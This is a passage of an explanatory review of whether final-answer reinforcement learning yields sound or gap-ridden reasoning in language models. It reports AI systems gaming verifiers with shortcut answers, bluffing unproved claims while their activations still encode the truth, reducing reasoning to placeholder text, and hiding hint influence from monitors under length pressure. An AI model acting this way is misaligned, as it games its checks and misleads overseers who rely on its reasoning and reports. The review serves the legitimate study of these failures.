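Guo and colleagues' zero out of 13 is now out of date. At the 2025 IMO, the best AI systems earned 35 of 42 points, and in July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to earn all 42, according to Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). The company submitted its solutions to the contest's organisers for grading. Huawei also announced a perfect score, and only seven of the 666 human contestants earned one, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026).

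Stricter marking doesn't change this. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a standard that gives a proof 7 points if the argument is complete and 0 if any step it depends on lacks a proof. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed the contest under that standard. The weaker models in the same comparison failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs.

A perfect score shows that a model can write complete proofs when a grader will read them, but not what it writes when only the answer counts, as in the 2025 measurements. Ren and colleagues' shortcut rates are the closest 2026 evidence on that question.

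Models still fail many proofs in harder mathematics. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 245 proof problems, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. The best model tested, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 64.5% on the undergraduate problems and 48.9% on the doctoral ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59% and 40%. In the second round of First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics, the best model got six or seven of ten questions right (Howlett, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, 2026).

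The scores on Kong and colleagues' benchmark probably make the models look worse than they are. The researchers removed problems on which models' proofs consistently passed a preliminary check. Their final marker, a model they had trained themselves, accepted a proof only if it passed all eight of the marker's checks. On 94 proofs marked by experts, this model accepted 79% of the valid ones and rejected 85% of the invalid ones. If it did equally well on GPT-5.5's undergraduate proofs, about 77% of them were valid.

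A failed proof does not necessarily contain a hidden gap. Of GPT-5.5's 94 failures, 41 came from misreading the problem or choosing a wrong plan. Kong and colleagues classed 26 as reasoning errors, a category that includes unjustified leaps but also circular arguments and miscalculations. For a much smaller model, reasoning errors made up 81 of 177 failures.

### How much depends on the marker

The two flawed solvers described earlier both found that x² − y² = 15 has two solutions, one despite a harmless slip and the other by writing "Clearly there are no others". Under Guo and colleagues' definition, both reasoned unsoundly. By contrast, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had annotators look for the first false statement and did not count a plausible but unjustified claim as an error. Under this rule, the first solver would fail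 and the second would pass. A model could therefore skip every hard step and still do very well, as long as its claims were true.

Markers also differ over mistakes that the model corrects. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* counts a false statement as an error even when the solution later corrects it. Mang and colleagues told their judge to ignore corrected mistakes, and the IMO-style grading instructions in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) allow full marks for a correct proof that follows discarded attempts. Models that write out exploratory reasoning before their solution would score much worse under the first rule.

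Those IMO-style instructions give 6 points out of 7 for a nearly complete proof with small gaps, so researchers have to decide whether a 6 is a pass. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) counts it as one. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) counts only a 7 as correct, and also accepting a 6 changed the measured accuracy of most of the model judges.

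Model judges add their own errors by accepting invalid proofs and rejecting valid ones. Kong and colleagues had experts mark 888 proofs and asked models to judge the same ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but caught only 38% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 caught 73% of the invalid ones but rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, often about conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation. A study that used Claude as its judge would find far fewer flawed proofs in the same set than one that used GPT-5.5.

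Mang and colleagues' judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, tended to be stricter than the human markers. It missed only 9 of the 304 solutions that they considered flawed, but it also flagged 93 of the 555 that they had passed. The difference was largest on MATH, the easiest test set, where Gemini flagged 94 of the 316 solutions with right answers, more than twice the 44 that the humans flagged.

Checking an automatic grader against human scores gives only limited assurance. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), an automatic grader's scores correlate with human scores at 0.93, but the grader can be less accurate on AI-written proofs. The researchers suggest that when the grader and humans disagree, the system writing the proofs may have exploited the grader's weaknesses.

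Some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect markers, because proofs in ordinary language leave out steps. *The Inferences We Make Along the Way*, a blog post about models' proofs, gives an example from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The usual solution begins by reducing the problem to its simplest case, which writers typically justify in a sentence or two, but the full justification in the post takes a long paragraph. A marker who accepts the short version has to trust that the writer could have supplied the rest, but one who requires the full version will find a gap in solutions that most mathematicians would accept.

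Careful evaluators deal with this by agreeing on standards in advance and also reading the solutions themselves. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the team behind the MathArena evaluation platform graded models on the 2026 USA olympiad. The team wrote a detailed rubric for each problem and took the lowest of three automated scores. They then went through every solution by hand, mainly to check that every model had lost the same number of points for the same omission.

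## What does a final-answer reward do to a weak step during training?

Nobody reads solutions this closely when a model trains on final-answer rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, is the usual algorithm for turning these rewards into changes to the model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes training with GRPO or its variant DAPO as standard for improving mathematical reasoning.

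### One number for the whole solution

GRPO calculates a solution's advantage within its group as follows:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the solution's reward, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. When rewards are 1 or 0, m is the share of right answers and s is √(m(1 − m)). Some systems score a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, but the formula gives the same advantages either way.

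*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains that every token (a word or a fragment of one) in a solution gets that solution's advantage, so training makes all of them more likely or all of them less likely.

Three of the four earlier solutions to x² − y² = 15 have the right answer, so treating the four as a group gives an m of 0.75 and an s of about 0.43. The complete derivation, the derivation with a harmless slip and the jump with "clearly" each get +0.58, while the careful derivation with a miscount at the end gets −1.73. The word "clearly" therefore gets the same positive push as the factoring in the complete derivation, and the sound factoring in the miscounted solution gets the same negative push as the miscount.

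Three of the four solutions use factoring, and their advantages add up to −0.58, while the one that tries small numbers and jumps gets +0.58. This group would push the model away from factoring, but four solutions are a small sample, and the next group might push it back. Over a long training run, the effect depends on which kind of solution does better on average.

### Why sound reasoning should win on average

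Wen and colleagues argue for final-answer rewards with a theorem about these averages that has two premises. The first, which they call logical coherence, is that sound reasoning leads to the right answer with some probability α, and unsound reasoning with a lower probability β. They expect this to hold because models have learned strong logical habits from pretraining on a huge amount of text. The second is that the group is large enough for m and s to be close to their expected values, and contains both right and wrong answers, so that s is not zero.

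If a share p of the solutions is sound, the average reward m is pα + (1 − p)β. Putting this into the advantage formula gives the average advantage of each kind of solution:

- sound: (1 − p)(α − β) / s
- unsound: −p(α − β) / s

Since α is greater than β, the average is positive for sound solutions and negative for unsound ones. Wen and colleagues conclude that each update makes sound reasoning more likely.

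Suppose that 40% of a model's solutions are sound, and that 95% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones reach the right answer. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean reward m is 0.56 and the standard deviation s is about 0.50.

| Kind of solution | Number in 100 | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, right answer | 38 | +0.89 |
| Sound, wrong answer | 2 | −1.13 |
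| Unsound, right answer | 18 | +0.89 |
| Unsound, wrong answer | 42 | −1.13 |

The average advantage is +0.79 for sound solutions and −0.52 for unsound ones, as the theorem predicts. But the unsound average is negative only because most unsound solutions get the answer wrong. The 18 that get it right, about a third of all right answers, are reinforced exactly as much as the sound ones.

Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training as accidental routes to right answers disappear, which would widen the gap between α and β. But β rises in a very simple model of training, where each update multiplies the probability of every solution with a right answer by the same factor and shrinks the probability of every other solution. Among solutions with right answers, the ratio of sound to unsound stays at 38 to 18. Once the wrong answers are gone, 68% of all solutions are sound, up from 40%, and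 the other 32% are unsound but have right answers. β is then 1, and the reward no longer changes the model.

Real training should do better than this, because a model carries habits from one problem to another. A false rule that happens to work on one problem will give wrong answers on others, where the reward will discourage it. This helps less with gaps in reasoning, because a model that asserts true claims without proving them can keep doing so on every problem as long as it guesses well.

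In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a result close to the simple model's prediction. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on final-answer rewards and used another model to look for flaws in its solutions. As accuracy rose, the share of right answers with flawed solutions stayed at around 30%. This is compatible with the theorem, since sound solutions did become more common. Flawed solutions with right answers also became more common, while wrong answers became less common.

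Ding and colleagues also argue that flawed solutions speed up learning at first. When a model can't yet solve a problem properly, a lucky or incomplete solution may be the only one in the group with a positive advantage, and it can help the model progress to a full solution.

Outside mathematics, answers can improve even more than reasoning does. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes training a model on logic problems with a reward modelled on DeepSeek's. On the hard problems, the share of right answers rose from 46% to 91%, but the reasoning was often still invalid.

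### Models choose an approach, not soundness

Wen and colleagues also use their theorem to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's solutions got longer during training. If long solutions are right more often than short ones, the same proof, with "long" in place of "sound" and "short" in place of "unsound", shows that training favours length. The substitution works for any two kinds of solution, because the only fact about soundness the proof uses is how often it leads to the right answer.

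A model can start a derivation, but it can't ensure that the derivation will be sound. It can also jump to an answer it recalls and write some text around it. Suppose derivations reach the right answer 70% of the time and jumps 80%, and the model attempts a derivation in 40% of its solutions. The average reward is then 0.76, and the average advantage is −0.14 for derivations and +0.09 for jumps, so training favours jumping.

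The premise of the theorem can hold in the same group. Suppose 40 of 100 solutions are derivations, of which 26 are sound and right, 2 are flawed but right, and 12 are flawed and wrong. The other 60 are jumps, all unsound, of which 48 are right. Every sound solution has the right answer, compared with 68% of the unsound ones. Sound solutions get an average advantage of +0.56 and unsound ones −0.20, but derivations as a whole are still right less often than jumps. Training would make the model better at finishing derivations but less likely to start them. Whether sound solutions became more common would depend on which change was faster.

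The preference would reverse if derivations became correct more than 80% of the time before the model gave up on them. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) observed this kind of race in small models. The models had to judge whether a goal followed from a set of facts and rules. A model earned a fixed reward b for answering yes, even without a valid proof. It earned r for answering no, but only if it also correctly listed everything that did follow.

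When the goal didn't follow, claiming that it did was a bluff that always earned a reward of b. An honest answer earned r with probability p, the model's chance of getting the list right, so bluffing earned more on average whenever b was greater than pr. Bottman and Oblomkov ran four training runs in which honest answers initially earned 5% less than bluffs on average. The share of honest answers fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% as the models got better at making the lists. When honest answers initially earned 20% less, they disappeared before the models could improve enough. They also disappeared whenever bluffing earned more and honest answers received a random reward with the same initial average, because getting better at the lists then didn't increase the reward.

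Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, give more direct evidence that training works by selecting approaches. They sorted models' solutions by approach on three kinds of task, including number puzzles and hard competition-style mathematics. After training on final-answer rewards, the models used the approaches with high success rates more and the others less, while each approach's own success rate often barely changed. If that is typical, a derivation that starts out less successful than a jump to a recalled answer may stay less successful. None of the approaches they studied was such a jump, though, so this comparison remains untested.

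Jumping is most likely to win when a derivation is long and easy to get wrong but the answer is easy to remember or guess. The small model's 64 blind guesses often included the right answer, which suggests that this situation is not rare. The way developers prepare problems can make it more common. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an openly released training system, used a model to rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer was (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. This makes answers easy to check, but it also lets wrong expressions pass by numerical coincidence, as 9/20 did for 7/22.

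On other problems, skipping a step gives the wrong answer, so the reward discourages it. Zhang and colleagues show a competition problem with two overlapping families of solutions. A model without reinforcement learning missed the overlap and got the wrong answer, while the version trained on final-answer rewards checked for it and got the right one. In the earlier problem, a model can skip the proof that there is no third pair without losing reward, because there is no third pair and the answer is still correct.

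Zhang and colleagues also found that most of the improvement came from a few choices. They let the untrained model write solutions but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. Just making the untrained model begin with "Alright", as the trained one did, recovered 35%. How a solution begins can therefore affect the rest of it, although these experiments didn't measure whether the resulting solutions were sound.

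### When every sampled answer is right

If every solution in a group has the right answer, all the rewards equal the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem no longer affects the model. *DAPO* reports that this happened to more and more problems as training went on. Its method leaves out these groups, along with those in which every answer is wrong.

So if a model always answers 2 to the problem about x² − y² = 15, and always writes "Clearly there are no others", training on that problem will never change this. Only training on other problems could. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the model came to answer most of the easier questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of its solutions still contained flaws.

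Just before that point, the formula can give a careful solution a large penalty. If 15 of 16 solutions are right, each right one gets +0.26 and the wrong one gets −3.87. The wrong one might be the only full derivation in the group, with a slip in its last line. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* attributes this to the division by s, which gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and recommends removing that division.

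### Does the reward pay for hiding the gap?

A final-answer reward can leave gaps in a model's reasoning uncorrected, and it can train the model to skip steps instead of deriving them. But it doesn't reward hiding a gap, because a solution that admits the gap gets the same score as one that confidently skips over it, provided both reach the same final answer.

Training could still change the wording. Solutions that admit doubts are probably wrong more often than confident ones. If so, the substitution that worked for length also works for confidence, and training will favour confident wording. The model would come to sound more certain even though leaving out a particular doubt never increased its reward.

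A final-answer reward discourages giving up, and Ren and colleagues suggest that this is why models take shortcuts. A guess that the model can check against the problem's conditions has some chance of earning the reward, whereas giving up has none, and a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model searched for it or derived it. They present this as a conjecture and have not tested it by training a model. Even if they are right, the reward would push models to give an answer, but not to hide how they found it.

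Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment rewarded bluffing, since a model earned the reward for the unproved claim even when the claim was false. Before training, they fitted a simple classifier to one model's internal activations to tell puzzles in which the goal followed from those in which it didn't. Ten training runs ended with the model almost always bluffing. The classifier still ranked the two kinds of puzzle correctly 92% to 99% of the time, so the models had stopped reporting information that was still present in their activations. With a final-answer reward in mathematics, by contrast, a model is rewarded for an unproved claim only if the final answer is right.

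### Length penalties and skipped steps

Long solutions take more compute to generate, so developers often add a reward for brevity, which gives a model an incentive to leave things out. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common version: a right answer earns 1 − γL and a wrong answer earns 0, where L is the number of tokens and γ is a small constant.

Suppose γ is 0.001, a derivation takes 200 tokens and a jump takes 50. If derivations are right 90% of the time and jumps 80%, the plain answer reward favours derivations. With the length penalty, a correct derivation earns 0.80 and a correct jump 0.95, so derivations average 0.72 and jumps 0.76, and the reward favours jumps. Real solutions often run to thousands of tokens, with a smaller γ.

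The effect is even stronger when every answer is right. In a group of two derivations and two jumps, all with the right answer, every advantage is zero without the penalty. With it, each derivation gets −1 and each jump gets +1. Making γ smaller doesn't help, because dividing by s scales the difference back up, so the model gets a full-sized push toward jumping unless training excludes such groups. *SmartThinker* (2026) criticizes fixed length rewards under GRPO for the same reason, since they can give a correct but long solution a negative advantage, as if it were wrong.

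A length penalty also rewards deleting an admission of a gap. "Clearly there are no others" is about half as long as "I found two pairs and have not ruled out more". But deleting a sound line of the same length would earn the same reward, so the penalty encourages omission in general rather than hiding weak steps in particular. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticises penalties on whole solutions for treating every step as equally valuable, and proposes cutting the steps that contribute least to solving the problem. That could make things worse for proofs if the method assigns little value to steps that only justify an answer the model has already reached.

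GRPO itself may slightly favour brevity. Its original form divides each solution's push by the number of tokens in the solution, so each token in the 50-token jump would get four times the push of a token in the 200-token derivation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this favours short solutions among right answers and long ones among wrong answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect on GRPO is small because the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance. Some newer versions, including DAPO, have dropped this division.

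Badly designed length rewards can destroy reasoning. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on 50 reward formulas that an automated search produced. One gave its largest bonus for right answers with at most 30 words of reasoning. The model learned to write almost no reasoning and then an arbitrary number, and got 1,270 of 1,319 test answers wrong. Another formula rewarded reasoning of between 100 and 400 characters, and the model learned to write short, incomplete derivations. These failures were easy to notice because the answers got worse. A penalty that removed the justification but left the answers right would be much harder to notice.

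Mild length penalties can be harmless or even useful, at least for accuracy. DAPO deducts nothing until a solution reaches 16,384 tokens, then gradually increases the deduction to a full point at 20,480. Adding this penalty raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 38% to 41%. Under a cruder rule that penalized every solution over the limit, sound reasoning could lose marks just for being long. The team found that ignoring those solutions during training worked better.

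Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three small reasoning models on 2,223 competition problems using three kinds of length pressure. One cut solutions off at a fixed limit, another gave the model a target length and penalized misses, and the third rewarded correct solutions for being shorter than others in the same group. The researchers then looked at the models' reasoning on other tasks, such as predicting whether a patient has diabetes.

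They first measured how much a model's reasoning on one case helped an observer predict its answers on similar cases. This fell in 11 of 15 comparisons, mainly because the models had become less consistent in their answers. How much the reasoning had shortened mattered less. In one model, the reasoning shrank by 65% and became slightly more helpful to the observer.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a model's reasoning revealed what had influenced its answer. When a user's political views swayed a model, its reasoning usually showed this, even when 70% shorter. Misleading hints in medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a certain answer, were harder to detect under the tightest length target. In one model, the share of hinted answers whose reasoning seemed to ignore the hint rose from 6% to 40%. The model made a clinical case for the answer, much as a solver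 might write "clearly" instead of admitting a guess. Another model more often mentioned the hint but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion it had reached on medical grounds.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite mixed earlier results. MacDermott and others found that a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on how much the reasoning revealed, though some models avoided the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and others predicted that length penalties would make reasoning less revealing, and confirmed this on toy tasks. None of these experiments counted the gaps in mathematical solutions. To do that, researchers would need to train the same model with and without a length penalty and compare how many of its right answers depend on steps it never justified.

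## Does training on final answers make written reasoning better or worse?

Several teams have measured a model's reasoning before and after training on final answers, and their results differ. In competition mathematics, sound reasoning became more common, but correct answers increased faster. On puzzles that a small model can learn to solve without reasoning, the written reasoning often shrank to filler.

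### Soundness in a 32-billion-parameter model

Wen and colleagues tested their theorem by repeating the DAPO training run on Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters. Their run reached about 44% accuracy, below the 50% the DAPO team had reported. They classed each of the 17,000 training questions as easy if the untrained model had answered it correctly at least once in 64 attempts, and as hard otherwise. For each question, they then tracked the share of solutions that reached the right answer and the share of those correct solutions that had sound reasoning.

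The share of right answers with sound reasoning began to rise in the first few training steps and kept rising on both easy and hard questions. On AIME 2024, which was not used in training, solutions that were both right and sound became clearly more common within 20 steps. But the share rose slowly, and on hard questions accuracy rose faster. By step 180, as described earlier, the model had near-perfect accuracy on most easy questions, but many of its solutions were flawed.

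Training can increase the number of correct answers with flawed reasoning even as the share with sound reasoning rises. Suppose accuracy rises from 20% to 80%, and the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rises from 50% to 70%. Out of every 100 solutions, the number with correct answers and sound reasoning rises from 10 to 56, and the number with correct answers but flawed reasoning rises from 10 to 24.

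Wen and colleagues also compared the base model with a finished DAPO model to answer an objection from Yue and colleagues, who had found that a base model catches up with a trained one when both get many attempts at each problem. That finding suggests that training only helps a model find answers it could already reach. Wen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they counted only final answers. But 1,024 random guesses at an AIME problem would include the right answer 64% of the time. When they required at least one attempt with both a right answer and sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was especially large on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended. It was less apparent on two easier test sets, and there was no improvement on one with many physics problems.

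All these verdicts on soundness came from a judge model with 8 billion parameters, a quarter of the size of the model whose solutions it graded. Wen and colleagues ran the judge several times on each solution, reported results under lenient, majority and strict rules, and checked some verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. They acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes and that its verdicts on the same solution sometimes conflicted. If it made mistakes at a constant rate, they would make a real improvement harder to detect but would not create a false one. A more serious possibility is that training made solutions look more orderly and the small judge rated them as sounder for that reason.

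### Does the model use what it writes?

Even sound reasoning may have no effect on the answer if the model settled on that answer before writing. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures two properties that judging soundness would not capture.

The first property, which they call causal importance, is how much the answer depends on the reasoning. Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token, make the model answer at once, and record the probability it gives to the answer it eventually chose. If p_k is that probability after k tokens and p_T the probability after all T of them, the score is

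dependence = (1/T) × the sum over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Take a solver who answers 2 to the problem about x² − y² = 15. If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.95 at every cut, the score is zero, because the reasoning made no difference. If the probability is 0.3 through the first half of the text and 0.95 after that, the score is about 0.13, on a scale that runs to 0.69 with natural logarithms.

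The other property, sufficiency, is whether a reader could recover the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete every mention of the answer from the text and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues call this a permissive test, since reasoning can pass without containing every necessary step. A low score is more informative, because it means the text gives a reader very little help in finding the answer.

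Neither score measures whether the reasoning is correct. If a model can produce the answer immediately, its dependence is zero even when the derivation it then writes is flawless. A model can also score highly on both measures when its derivation contains calculation errors, as long as its answer depends on every false line.

### Forty tasks, many of them not mathematical

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that could follow instructions but had not had final-answer training. Yu and colleagues trained it separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated problems. Some tasks were mathematical, such as simplifying fractions and solving simple equations, but others involved sorting words, rotating matrices or filling in small sudoku grids.

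Dependence fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, dependence ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was largely fixed before it began to reason. Both scores rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Tasks that started with low scores tended to end with low scores, especially for sufficiency.

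One task gives the model a grid of numbers and a list of operations to perform on it. After training, the model typically wrote that it needed to perform each operation step by step, repeated the list (remove the third column, replace every 8 with a 6, and so on) and ended its reasoning without writing down an intermediate grid. A different model, Llama 3.2-3B, wrote even less on futoshiki, a puzzle in which the solver places numbers to satisfy inequality signs. By the end of training, its entire reasoning was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

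To test whether such reasoning helped, Yu and colleagues trained more copies to answer directly, with the other settings unchanged. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned finished about 5 percentage points behind those that did not. On tasks where at least one score was high, they finished 18 points ahead. On the first group of tasks, training had taught the model to solve the problem without the text, and the reward did not encourage keeping the text informative.

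This looks like indifference rather than concealment, because writing a placeholder earned the model no extra reward. GRPO's slight preference for short correct solutions is an unlikely cause, because the researchers got similarly uninformative text on five tasks with Dr. GRPO, a variant designed to remove that preference.

### The result on hard mathematics

On the hardest problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition questions, dependence improved from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the decline does not always occur, and that training can improve reasoning where success seems to require better intermediate steps.

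Their example shows why this is not enough to show that the reasoning is sound. The question asks for the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), so its area is 4.5. Before training, the model described the two boundaries and gave up without calculating anything. After training, it wrote a much longer solution that found one corner correctly but then described the region as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). That triangle has a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, so its area also happens to be 4.5.

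This solution is a numerical coincidence of the kind Mang and colleagues catalogued, even though a reader can easily follow it to its answer and the answer may well depend on the calculation.

### Expert examples and extra rewards

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to show the model good reasoning before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks outside standard mathematics on which both scores had ended near zero, and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write solutions as if teaching a student. They trained the small model to imitate the reasoning in these solutions but not the final answers, then gave it ordinary final-answer training.

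| Expert solutions shown | Dependence after training | Sufficiency after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The final-answer reward was the same in every case, so its effect on reasoning depends heavily on how the model reasons when training starts. The reward can reinforce informative solutions if they are already common and succeed more often, but it has little to reinforce if the model hardly ever writes one. The examples also taught the model how to do the tasks, which probably accounts for some of the gain in accuracy.

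The second remedy needs no expert. The researchers added either the dependence score or the sufficiency score to the reward for a right answer. Rewarding either score generally raised the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so they also ran a stricter test that removed paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained.

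The resulting solutions contained more concrete steps, but not necessarily correct ones. One task asks for the fewest swaps that make a string of ones and zeros alternate. With the plain reward, the model wrote that it would check both possible patterns and count the swaps, but never did. With the reward for dependence, it wrote out two lists of about 20 apparently arbitrary numbers and gave the answer as 557, far more swaps than a string of that length could need. This is some improvement for a grader looking for hidden gaps, because a false number is easier to spot than a missing argument.

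*Why2Speak* (2026) gives another reason for caution about rewarding dependence. It tested a similar reward on models that decide when to act and when to abstain, and the reward did not make their reasoning more faithful. The proposed explanation is that a model can come to depend on the presence of text in the reasoning section without depending more on its content. Yu and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way because sufficiency also rose, and a separate reader can recover an answer only from the words themselves.

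### Coherent steps and weak checkers

The change was more favourable on grade-school word problems. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025), Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on these problems and had GPT-4o look for errors in its solutions, such as a false assumption, a misapplied rule or a slip in arithmetic. They called a solution coherent if GPT-4o found none. Where both the original and the trained model could reach the right answer, the trained model's solutions were coherent more often, on up to 96% of problems. Where only the trained model succeeded, the figure was about 85%. The original model scored 0% on those problems by definition, because the researchers assessed coherence only when the answer was right.

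Samineni and colleagues distinguish coherence from validity. Each line of a solution can look reasonable next to the lines around it while the whole fails to establish the answer. GPT-4o was also a weak judge. It correctly classified 57.8% of 200 solutions labelled by people. Half of those solutions contained no errors, so a judge that never reported an error would have scored 50%. The study supports the modest claim that visible local mistakes became rarer in a very small model on easy problems. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, add that a model's accuracy on such problems can rise without its internal signals of an error becoming clearer.

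What a model learns also depends on which outputs the checker accepts. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained two identical models on logic puzzles in which the solver must find a general rule that explains some examples. One checker accepted any output that labelled the given examples correctly, so a bare list of the labels would pass. The other renamed the objects before testing, so such lists failed but real rules still worked. The model trained with the weaker checker increasingly submitted shortcuts, while the one trained with the stricter checker hardly ever did.

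These puzzles are not mathematical, and the shortcuts were in the submitted answers, not in the reasoning before them. But the experiment isolates the effect of the checker better than comparing different companies' models would. Grading mathematics by matching final answers resembles the experiment's weaker check.

### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) gave two small models hints that could change their answers, and tested whether another model could tell from the reasoning that a hint had influenced the answer. When training used only mathematics, the detection score rose by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps, on a scale from 0 to 1, then fell by 0.04 over the next 500. The models did not depend more on their reasoning as the score rose.

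| Researchers | Model size (parameters) | Tasks | Property measured | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 32 billion | competition mathematics | sound share of right answers | rose slowly |
| Ding and colleagues | 7 billion | competition mathematics | flawed share of right answers | stayed near 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | 3 billion | 40 varied tasks | dependence and sufficiency | fell on 19 and 17 tasks |
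| Samineni and colleagues | 0.5 billion | grade-school problems | no detected error in right answers | rose |
| Xiong and colleagues | 1.5 and 4 billion | science, code and general questions | visible influence of hints | rose, then slipped |

A model could improve on one of these properties and get worse on another. If it learned to recall an answer and attach a correct textbook derivation, Wen and colleagues' judge would score its reasoning higher, while Yu and colleagues' dependence score would fall to zero. People may also judge solutions differently from models. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues found in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024) that training for correctness alone made solutions harder for people to check.

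The effect of final-answer training depends partly on the task, because some answers are hard to reach without written working. A small model can apparently learn to rotate a grid in its internal computation, but it is less likely to solve a long competition problem that way. Difficulty alone does not guarantee sound reasoning, though, because a hard problem can have an easily guessed answer. A random guess among four options will be right about a quarter of the time, however hard the question is. Ding and colleagues found that after ordinary final-answer training, a 32-billion-parameter model had flawed reasoning behind 15.5% of its right answers on AIME 2024, but behind 45.7% on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

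A larger model seems to help too. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on most tasks, while sufficiency generally rose in a 7-billion-parameter model. This fits the theoretical argument in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) that whether a final-answer reward can teach correct intermediate steps depends on the structure of the problem and the quality of the base model. If the base model is poor, a correct step may not lead to a right answer often enough for training to favour it.

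Both teams trained on the same set of competition problems with similar methods, so the task does not explain why Wen's share rose while Ding's stayed flat. The models differed in size and earlier training (Ding's specialised in mathematics), and the teams used different judges. Any of these differences could be responsible.

### The comparison nobody has made

Ding and colleagues came closest to a controlled test by training two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on the same problems. One received the plain final-answer reward, and the other lost reward when a judge found a flaw in a solution with the right answer. According to an automatic judge, the penalty cut the share of flawed solutions among right answers from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024 and from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025. On the multiple-choice questions, the share fell only from 45.7% to 42.0%.

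The judge that assigned the penalty was trained on verdicts from the model that later counted the flawed solutions, so the penalty and the measurement were not independent. Ding and colleagues also checked 60 right answers from each copy by hand and found 15 flawed solutions under the plain reward and 9 under the penalty. This difference is in the same direction as the model's count, but it could easily have arisen by chance. The comparison also shows only that the plain reward leaves flaws that another reward might remove, not whether it added any to those the untrained model would have produced.

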